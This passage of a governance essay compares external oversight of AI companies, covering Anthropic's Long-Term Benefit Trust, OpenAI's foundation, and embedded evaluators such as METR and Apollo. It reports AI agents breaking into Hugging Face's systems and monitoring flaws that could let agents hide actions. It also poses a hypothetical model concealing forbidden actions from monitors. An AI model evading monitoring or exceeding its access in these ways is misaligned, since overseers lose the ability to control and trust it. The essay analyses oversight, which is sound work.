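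Yoshino and Lemos acknowledge that content moderation differs from AI governance, including in the technical questions it raises. But they argue that the same principles for restraining power apply, because both involve a private company with immense power over the public. They add that if decisions about posts justified independent oversight, AI companies' decisions about their systems warrant at least as much, and that this oversight should begin before a catastrophe.

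Their reply is persuasive on the independence of the overseers. A company's power to dismiss or defund its judges is a problem whether they are judging a video or an AI model. The reply is less persuasive on the form of the oversight, because a panel that hears individual cases may not be able to prevent a danger, however serious. The Board's record supports using binding rulings for narrow questions with public evidence. It provides much less information about whether such a panel could assess secret technical evidence or stop a release worth billions of dollars.

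No AI company has yet tested this. The Oversight Board has said it will share what it has learned with AI developers, but Engadget found that no other company had publicly shown interest in working with it. Meta has so far declined to let the Board formalise its plan to work with other companies, according to GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*.

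## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of outsiders with no financial stake in Anthropic, elects and can remove four of the company's seven directors. Unlike Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on individual posts, the trustees make no decisions about individual models. The arrangement remained in place after Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November 2026, which valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

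### How outsiders came to elect the board

In an ordinary company, the directors appoint the chief executive. Only stockholders can elect, remove or sue the directors, so directors have strong reasons to put profit first. Anthropic changed this in two steps.

Anthropic first became a Delaware public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Willison (2026) found in the company's certificates that the original 2021 wording referred to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". A director could cite either version to justify delaying a model or releasing it sooner. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledged that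 this legal form allows directors to consider the public but does not make them answerable to it.

The trust is meant to supply that accountability. Anthropic wrote an early version into its investment documents in 2021, and in 2023 it created a special class of shares, Class T, that only the trust holds and that earns no money. The shares let the trustees elect and remove some of the company's directors. The number of these directors grew over time and as the company raised more funds, and Anthropic promised that they would be a majority within four years. The trust also receives notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company. Anthropic phased in the trust's power partly so that it could correct mistakes, and partly because it believed a young company works better with fewer people to satisfy.

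Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have elected their successors in consultation with Anthropic, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*. Anthropic cannot appoint replacements itself, the way Axon's directors could when they set up a new ethics council.

### The trustees

The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity, and is the only founding trustee still serving. Richard Fontaine, a former official at the National Security Council and the State Department, leads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Three more people joined in 2026:

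- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.
- Ben Bernanke, an economist and former chair of the US Federal Reserve, who joined in July.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist and former dean of science, who joined in October.

Cuéllar may have left since. In July, NDTV Profit's *Former Fed Chairman Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust* counted Cuéllar among four trustees, which would have left one of the five seats empty. UA.News' *Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*, retelling an October Fortune report, did not list Cuéllar and said that Stubbs had filled one of two vacancies.

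All of these trustees are professional advisers in the sense used earlier. None is a lay member, and no civil society organisation, trade union or group of users has a seat. Shah runs a charity, but he does not represent it on the trust. All made their careers in senior posts at American institutions, although people use Claude in many countries.

The trust also has less expertise in AI than it had at the start. Paul Christiano, a founding trustee and a leading researcher on keeping AI systems under human control, left in 2024 for a government post. Stubbs comes closest to replacing that expertise, having written about how AI models can make research hard to reproduce, but his main field is astrophysics. Bernanke's experience of a financial crisis inside a central bank could help the trust judge economic disruption, but not whether a model can deceive its testers.

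The directors the trust has chosen also come mainly from business and government. They include Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

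### What the stock-market filing added

In October 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. It describes five classes of shares, with most of the voting power held by people who own relatively little of the company.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Electing and removing four of the seven directors |
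| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the remaining directors |
| A | Public investors and others | One vote per share on general matters |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few special matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Google and Amazon | Almost nothing |

The founders' share is new. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four can direct the full 50.1% while all seven remain. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that if fewer than three remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, and Anthropic then cancels the Class F and Class E shares without paying for them. The trust would then be the most powerful voter in the company.

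Anthropic warned investors that the trust's interests may differ from theirs, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. A company would have little reason to give that warning about a trust with no real power. The warning also protects Anthropic, since it makes it harder for investors to claim later that they weren't told.

Because the trust alone elects most of Anthropic's board, Nasdaq classes it as a "controlled company" and excuses it from having an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on that committee, which would otherwise have excluded her as an insider.

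### A hypothetical vote

Suppose Anthropic has trained a model whose safeguards fall short of its published safety policy. The chief executive wants to relax the policy and release the model. The company consults the trustees, who object, but at this stage they can only advise.

The board then approves the change 4–3, with one of the four directors the trust elected joining the three it did not. That director has done nothing improper, because directors owe their duties to the company and need not vote as the trustees would like.

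The trustees can, however, remove that director and elect a replacement. If the replacement sides with the other three, the board can restore the old policy by 4–3. The same majority could dismiss the chief executive, which the trustees cannot do themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. All of this takes time, and if the company has released the model by then, a second vote can withdraw it but cannot undo any harm it has caused.

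If the founders dislike this outcome, they can use their 50.1% of the vote to change the other three directors, but they can't vote out the trust's four directors. Public investors have even less power. Even if they all opposed the founders, they would lose an ordinary vote by 49.9% to 50.1%, and they have no vote on the trust's directors.

The founders' remaining option would be to change the rules. In 2023 Anthropic described "failsafe" provisions that let stockholders alter the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority agrees. The required supermajority rose as the trust gained power. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives one threshold as 75% of certain voting shares until November 2025, and describes a second route that depended on founders and investors voting separately. This entry rests on an automated check of the source.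 Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust since the listing if the employees join them. The number of votes employees have on such matters depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity.

On that reading, the trustees could win the dispute over the model and then lose their powers. But the founders would first have to persuade many employees, probably in public. That would be harder for a chief executive than ignoring a private objection, because he would be asking staff to help him overrule the outsiders whom his company presents as guardians of its mission.

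### The trust and the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic calls its safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the version in force until February 2026, the chief executive and the executive in charge of the policy (the Responsible Scaling Officer) proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the trust. Before releasing a model that needed stronger protections, Anthropic also had to send the trustees its reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards.

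The trustees therefore saw more than most of the outside advisers described in earlier sections. They received written evidence at a set point in the process and could replace the directors who made the final decision. But the evidence came from the company, and a trustee with no background in machine learning would struggle to notice what a report had left out. Anthropic's later promise to admit embedded evaluators could give the trustees a second source of evidence. *The Filing*, a post on the blog thesythesis.ai, reports that the trust can also request an outside review of the company's risk reports. That power would be valuable, but the claim does not come from Anthropic.

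On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a new version. The old policy committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new one, Anthropic would not necessarily pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This was a major concession to commercial pressure, which the trust was mainly meant to resist. Anthropic argued that stopping alone would do little good if less careful companies carried on.

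There is no public evidence that the trustees changed the rewrite or any other decision about a model. They may have agreed with Anthropic's argument, objected and then relented, or persuaded the company to strengthen an even weaker draft. The trust had three members at the time, Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar, and Cuéllar had joined weeks before.

The public does not know whether any of Anthropic's trustees opposed the end of the pause pledge, although it knows how many of Axon's advisers voted against its drone. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the trustees' advice on each change to the policy.

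### Criticisms and Anthropic's replies

The earliest detailed criticism was that outsiders could not check whether the trust had any real power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that Anthropic had not published the trust's details and that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it. It mainly objected that Anthropic had never shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

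Anthropic had already partly answered this criticism when it introduced the trust. It called the structure an experiment that it was not yet ready to recommend to others, and it defended the failsafe provisions by saying that nobody gets such a design right the first time. Since then, the trustees have gained the board majority they were promised, and in its prospectus, Anthropic has disclosed far more about the different shares. These developments weaken the criticism but do not fully answer it, because the trustees have not yet openly used their power against the wishes of the founders or investors.

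Trustees also serve one-year terms, compared with three years for members of Meta's Oversight Board. A short term could make a trustee cautious, but the other trustees decide whether to renew it, so Anthropic cannot remove a critic by waiting for the term to end. In practice, the trustees seem to renew one another's terms. Shah has served since 2023, and two other founding trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, stayed until early 2026. The greater danger may be that a majority friendly with the company quietly declines to renew the term of a trustee who is not.

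The listing raised a newer concern, that founder control would overtake the trust. A professor of business ethics expressed this worry in *What should I say publicly about accountability of frontier*, while calling the trust the best remaining way to hold an AI company's leaders to their mission. Anthropic's prospectus described the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The founders' share protects the company from investors who want faster profits. But the trust also exists to check the founders, who run the company and own large amounts of its stock. If Mowshowitz is right about the override, the founders now need only their own employees' support to strip the trust of its power.

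*What could be more topical on the EAF* complained more broadly that fundraising and competition shape Anthropic's decisions more than its formal safety structures do. It also objected that at least one director elected by the trust had no visible interest in extreme risks from AI. Anthropic has said it wants thoughtful trustees with strong character and a deep understanding of AI's effects on society. It does not expect them to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy. But a decision such as dropping the pause pledge involves both commercial strategy and extreme risk.

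### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

OpenAI tried giving outsiders formal control first, and it went badly. In November 2023 the board of its nonprofit parent dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. OpenAI's staff campaigned for his return, as did investors led by Microsoft, and he was back within five days. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that two of the three directors who had dismissed him and then faced this campaign resigned.

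Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at his company. The structures do differ, as he said, because Anthropic's trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. But the pressure that defeated OpenAI's board came from employees whose shares would have lost value and from investors who could take their money elsewhere. Anthropic has such employees and investors too, and since November 2026 it has also had a share price, which would probably fall as soon as its directors dismissed Dario Amodei.

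OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Its commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. The change needed the cooperation of the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, because both officials supervise charities. They agreed not to oppose it on several conditions:

- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them.
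- On matters of safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of stockholders.
- The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the Foundation. It can order protective measures, including a halt to a model's release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board but may attend its meetings and see the information its directors receive.
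- OpenAI gives the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

On paper, several of the powers in OpenAI's structure exceed those of Anthropic's trust. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the whole board, while Anthropic's trust appoints four of seven directors. OpenAI's safety committee can stop a release directly, but Anthropic's trustees would first have to replace a director and hope the new one agreed with them. OpenAI's directors must disregard profit when deciding safety matters, whereas Anthropic's must balance safety against profit.

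The weakness at OpenAI is that the Foundation and the company it oversees have largely the same directors. When OpenAI restructured, Kolter was the only Foundation director not also on the company's board, so the Foundation's directors were mostly supervising themselves. The Foundation also received about a quarter of the company's stock, which gives it a large financial interest in OpenAI's success. Anthropic's trustees, by contrast, do not sit on Anthropic's board or own its stock.

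Anthropic and OpenAI's company are now both public benefit corporations, so both must balance profit against the public good. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) judged Anthropic's duty to do so more significant than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, but that duty no longer distinguishes the two companies. The important difference is that Anthropic's trustees are independent but have only indirect power, while OpenAI's foundation directors have direct power but are less independent.

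### Who could enforce each arrangement

An outsider who believed that Anthropic's trustees had neglected their duty could do very little in court. The trust is a "purpose trust", which serves an aim rather than named beneficiaries, so no member of the public can sue as a beneficiary. The trust agreement does allow enforcement by Anthropic and by groups of stockholders who have owned enough shares for long enough, but the trustees are supposed to watch the company and balance its investors' interests against the public's.

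Delaware's law on public benefit corporations offers another route, which Anthropic's listing made much cheaper. Stockholders can sue directors for failing to balance profit against the public good, but in a private company they need at least 2% of the shares, which would have cost about $22 billion at Anthropic's offer price. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough, so a wealthy campaigning group could buy the right to sue. It would probably lose, because a court will uphold a decision by informed directors with no conflict of interest unless no person of sound judgement would have approved it.

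At OpenAI, the attorneys general can act without buying anything. They have legal authority over charities and can measure OpenAI's conduct against its written commitments. If the company took away the Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a release, either official could demand an explanation and go to court. Members of the public can't compel them to do so, and an attorney general may hesitate to fight one of the state's most valuable companies. But both officials are elected, so voters and campaigners have some influence over them.

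California can fine developers that violate their own frameworks, but that power would have been little use in February 2026, when Anthropic changed its framework instead of violating it. A campaigner who thought the change reckless could have written to the trustees, but they had no obligation to reply.

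## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's safety committee judge their respective companies largely on evidence the companies supply. In autumn 2026, both companies agreed to let outside evaluators gather some of that evidence themselves. Anthropic gave six employees of METR, the non-profit that first proposed safety frameworks, access close to that of its own staff. OpenAI signed narrower agreements with METR and three other organisations. Neither company has announced that these evaluators can stop a release, so their influence depends on what they can see and publish.

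### From finished models to company records

Outside evaluators began by testing individual models. OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models before release since GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. These arrangements were informal at first, and METR acknowledged in an early statement, reproduced in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had no formal agreements or guaranteed access. GPT-4's evaluators also cautioned that they could not reliably judge its risks without testing the final version and training it further themselves.

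Evaluators need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists past evaluations and describes those of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships. The listed tests without company involvement covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose Chinese developers publish the weights for anyone to download.

Testing a finished model also leaves much of a company's conduct unexamined, such as whether it uses a more capable model internally or whether its staff acted on a warning. In 2025 METR therefore began reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company estimates how dangerous its models are and explains its reasoning. For the pilot report, METR received internal papers and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees.

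Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied heavily on unpublished material, including a survey of how staff used its models. Anthropic shared some of this material with METR, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* does not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold the material from the public.

METR's work soon covered whole companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer provided its most capable internal models and unpublished information about how it used and monitored them. METR could disclose only the unpublished information that the developer approved. In the same period, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. According to METR, the employee found several new weaknesses. By July, Anthropic's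 safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), included provisions for outside review that covered timing, access and the selection of reviewers.

That month, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, examine its internal records of the attack. The visit was planned for two days but took six, over three trips. According to Reuters, OpenAI provided a more complete set of transcripts only on the last trip, after the researchers had pointed out gaps. The researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

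Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) had described this kind of problem in January. They found that outside evaluators often have limited access to the model, limited information and little time, which can make their conclusions less reliable. They proposed a common way of describing access that covers the three separately, partly because the EU's code for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. A company can be generous in one respect but not in others. The Hugging Face investigators, for example, saw internal transcripts that an ordinary tester would never see, but they had less than a week on site to make sense of them.

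### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to improve its models more slowly. He committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would follow, and offered evaluators "employee-like access". A few days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

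At the end of the month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The one-page accord included independent evaluation as one of four safety measures. It is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding", and it has no rules on how the evaluations should work. The companies and their evaluators still had to negotiate who would see what, and who would control the reports.

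Two people familiar with those negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One of the two people said that by 8 October Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators.

Both companies disputed this description. Anthropic said it did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

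These accounts are compatible, because a company that never asks to approve a report can still control much of its content if the company decides which facts are confidential. Reuters also saw an existing contract that barred evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic published its terms on 15 October. It explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Evaluators are meant to solve this by examining the private information and sharing evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

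Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, which Reuters described:

| Tier | What evaluators can examine | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow questions agreed with Anthropic | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More information | Findings without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge |
| Third | Nearly what an employee can see | Similar rights to the second tier |

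METR was the only evaluator in the third tier when the scheme began. Six METR researchers have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

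Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, which UA.News lists as customer data, privileged legal material and details of model architecture. These are also the three things METR cannot see. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal what was redacted. If UA.News's list is complete, Anthropic has kept little power over what METR writes.

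SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological security, has much less freedom. It is in the first tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic will consider giving it more access and wider publication rights after that review. A company has good reason to be cautious with an organisation it has barely worked with, but the pending decision gives SecureBio a reason not to upset Anthropic.

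Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to regulators stationing permanent inspectors inside large banks. The day-to-day work may well be similar, but bank examiners work for the state and stay whether or not the bank likes their findings. Anthropic chose and invited METR, and no law requires the company to let it stay.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November and called them a first phase. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, set out what each organisation will examine:

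| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, producing two reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a test of monitoring systems should follow |
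| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of models' alignment after training | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish lessons |

Depending on the task, the assessors may see source code, training data, monitoring records and checkpoints (saved copies of a model at different stages of training). Apollo will use such evidence to test four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that no model has attempted this during internal use. OpenAI could not easily settle these claims in public by testing a finished product.

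Critics mainly objected that OpenAI had promised more. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that OpenAI in some cases approves the individual members of an assessor's team, and that it can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, risk security or expose intellectual property. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the article quotes these restrictions from the published announcements.

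OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that assessors also cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argued that talking with staff helps evaluators find their blind spots. Assessors who can speak only to approved people will mostly hear about problems OpenAI expects them to ask about.

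OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors were receiving deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and the questions they would study, but concluded that the agreements did not meet Altman's promise. OpenAI has linked the agreements to the White House Accord, which set a much lower standard.

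### One unfavourable finding under each set of terms

Suppose an evaluator finds that a model learned to hide forbidden actions from the company's monitoring software. Training records show 40 hidden actions. An engineer also mentions that managers knew about the problem a month before they fixed it.

At Anthropic, METR's team could find the 40 cases in the systems that the company's own risk assessors use. The engineer could speak to METR without asking permission, and METR could search for documents that confirm or contradict the engineer's account. METR would then write that the model had evaded monitoring and that managers had been slow to respond. Anthropic could require METR to remove some details, such as a description of the network design that made the evasion possible. But it could not block either finding, and METR could tell readers if it thought the redaction was unjustified.

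If a first-tier evaluator at Anthropic made the same discovery, the public might never learn of it. The evaluator would first need an assignment broad enough to include the training records. Anthropic could then refuse to approve the report, or approve it without the passage about managers. Readers of the published version could not tell that it was incomplete unless Anthropic allowed the evaluator to say so.

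At OpenAI, the 40 hidden actions would clearly fall within Apollo's assignment, and Apollo could report them if OpenAI had provided the relevant records. OpenAI could ask for confidential evidence to be removed, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because the finding was unfavourable. Apollo could explain how the redactions affected its conclusions. Readers would probably learn that the model had evaded monitoring, even if they could not see the examples that persuaded Apollo.

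The engineer's story would be harder to pursue. If OpenAI had not approved the engineer for interviews, Apollo would have to involve the company before discussing the matter properly, which would expose the engineer to the managers whose conduct was in question. Even if OpenAI had approved the engineer, Apollo could not publish anything based on the conversation unless OpenAI formally attested to it or Apollo established it independently. Independent proof would be difficult to find without the internal messages in which managers might have discussed the delay.

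If OpenAI declined to attest, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited the assessment. That is better than silence, but readers might learn only that OpenAI had refused to confirm something, not that its managers had waited a month.

The attestation rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees sometimes misremember or pass on rumours, and an evaluator should check a serious allegation before publishing it. But OpenAI is both the subject of the allegation and the easiest source of confirmation. A fairer rule would let a second employee confirm the story in confidence, and would let Apollo publish the allegation as unconfirmed if OpenAI did not answer by a deadline.

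### What redaction removes

METR's latest work at Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was published on 5 November and drew on about 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and it attributed much of the increase to AI. The published version keeps this conclusion, but most of the evidence for it was redacted.

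METR also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR judged that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic was about to list its shares and had reason to prefer a less critical review, so this is good evidence that METR can publish conclusions that are awkward for the company.

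METR did this work under an earlier and broader agreement that let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the removal, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Outside scientists therefore know roughly where the gaps are, but they cannot check whether METR interpreted the evidence correctly. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

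Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could also show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He called the redactions a trade-off and thought Anthropic had made the right decision.

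His safety argument is plausible, because a method that speeds up one company's research would probably speed up another's. But Anthropic also has a commercial reason for secrecy, and outsiders cannot tell which reason led to a particular redaction. The October terms should reduce this problem. If Anthropic can now redact only the three categories that UA.News lists, it could no longer redact much of what it removed in November, unless that material revealed the models' architecture. METR's first reports under those terms will test whether Anthropic has accepted that much disclosure.

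In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, argued for publishing the evidence as well as the verdict. She wrote that AI companies learn about one another's safety methods mainly from public documents, because privately sharing details with competitors is socially and legally difficult. She argued that publication also lets scientists who don't stand to gain from faster development join the discussion about safety standards and evaluate the evaluators, so a company gains less by hiring a friendly one.

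Cotra accepted that some redaction is unavoidable. The companies also have good reason to worry about trade secrets, since METR now works with two direct competitors. An evaluator who learned how Anthropic trains its models could help OpenAI, perhaps unintentionally. The companies discussed having employees observe evaluators and preventing evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

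Both precautions have drawbacks. Staff are less likely to speak openly in front of a company observer. An evaluator who has seen only one developer cannot compare its practices with a rival's, though an organisation could partly solve this by assigning a separate team to each developer and having the teams share only their conclusions.

OpenAI tried a stricter version in a pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test its monitoring of AI agents. OpenAI accompanied them on site and lent them devices that never left the building. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. METR and Redwood could not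 independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

The pilot still appears to have improved safety. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, although METR and Redwood had not verified this. Outsiders can help a company without telling the public much, but the public then has to trust the company's account of the repairs. Embedded evaluation is supposed to reduce the need for that trust. Apollo's November terms are better in this respect, because Apollo can explain how redactions affected its conclusions.

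### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In early October, between Altman's promise and the November agreements, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood.

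Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that the company was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of its intellectual property.

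Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it. All three feared that their dismissals would frighten colleagues out of speaking up, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI rejected this account, saying a thorough investigation had found that all three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes a company statement that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in their open letter, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI also told NPR that the violations had happened more than once and were not limited to work with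 an outside evaluator.

No published evidence settles the dispute. OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private, and the researchers say it never put in writing its reasons for dismissing at least one of them. The researchers had warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR the following month, but it was narrower than METR had wanted.

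Whichever account is right, an OpenAI employee may now hesitate to tell an evaluator something useful, for fear that it could count as mishandling information. The company could reduce this fear by publishing a clear rule on what staff may share with embedded evaluators and promising not to punish anyone who follows it.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

On 18 September, six days after the pledges, a group of evaluators and researchers published AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed the letter at first, and the number had passed 200 by mid-October. It set five conditions:

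- Evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control. They should not belong to a frontier developer, do other significant business with it, or accept payment that depends on their findings.
- Developers should use several organisations with different viewpoints and expertise, and let them report disagreements.
- Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and be able to communicate directly with the company's board. Any redaction should have a time limit and a specific justification, such as privacy, security or important intellectual property.
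- Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators need funding that would survive them.
- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

The letter recommends AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), a standard from the same Forum, as one way to put such conditions into practice. Among other things, AEF-1 requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were among its early adopters. Several people from these organisations also signed the letter, so evaluators were partly setting the terms of their own employment. Their interests match the public's on editorial control, but perhaps less so on secure funding.

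METR's position at Anthropic nearly meets the conditions on access and publication, while Apollo's position at OpenAI falls well short on access to staff. OpenAI followed the advice to use several organisations but gave each a different subject, so readers will rarely be able to compare two independent opinions on the same question. The fourth condition protects evaluators from retaliation but does not mention the employees who help them.

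The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, Accenture's AI company. Accenture also does other business with Anthropic, so an unfavourable report from Faculty could harm a commercial relationship that matters to Accenture. Anthropic's own criteria rule out evaluators that hold its equity or depend on it financially. A consultancy as large as Accenture might earn too little from Anthropic to be financially dependent on it, but the only criterion in the Forum's stricter test is whether the business is significant. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, said that evaluators "are only useful if people can trust what they report".

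Goodfire's work with OpenAI raises a similar question about independence. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests some independence. But Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers debug and improve training runs, which Mowshowitz compared to contract work. This may benefit OpenAI greatly, but Goodfire's presence does not mean that OpenAI is being audited.

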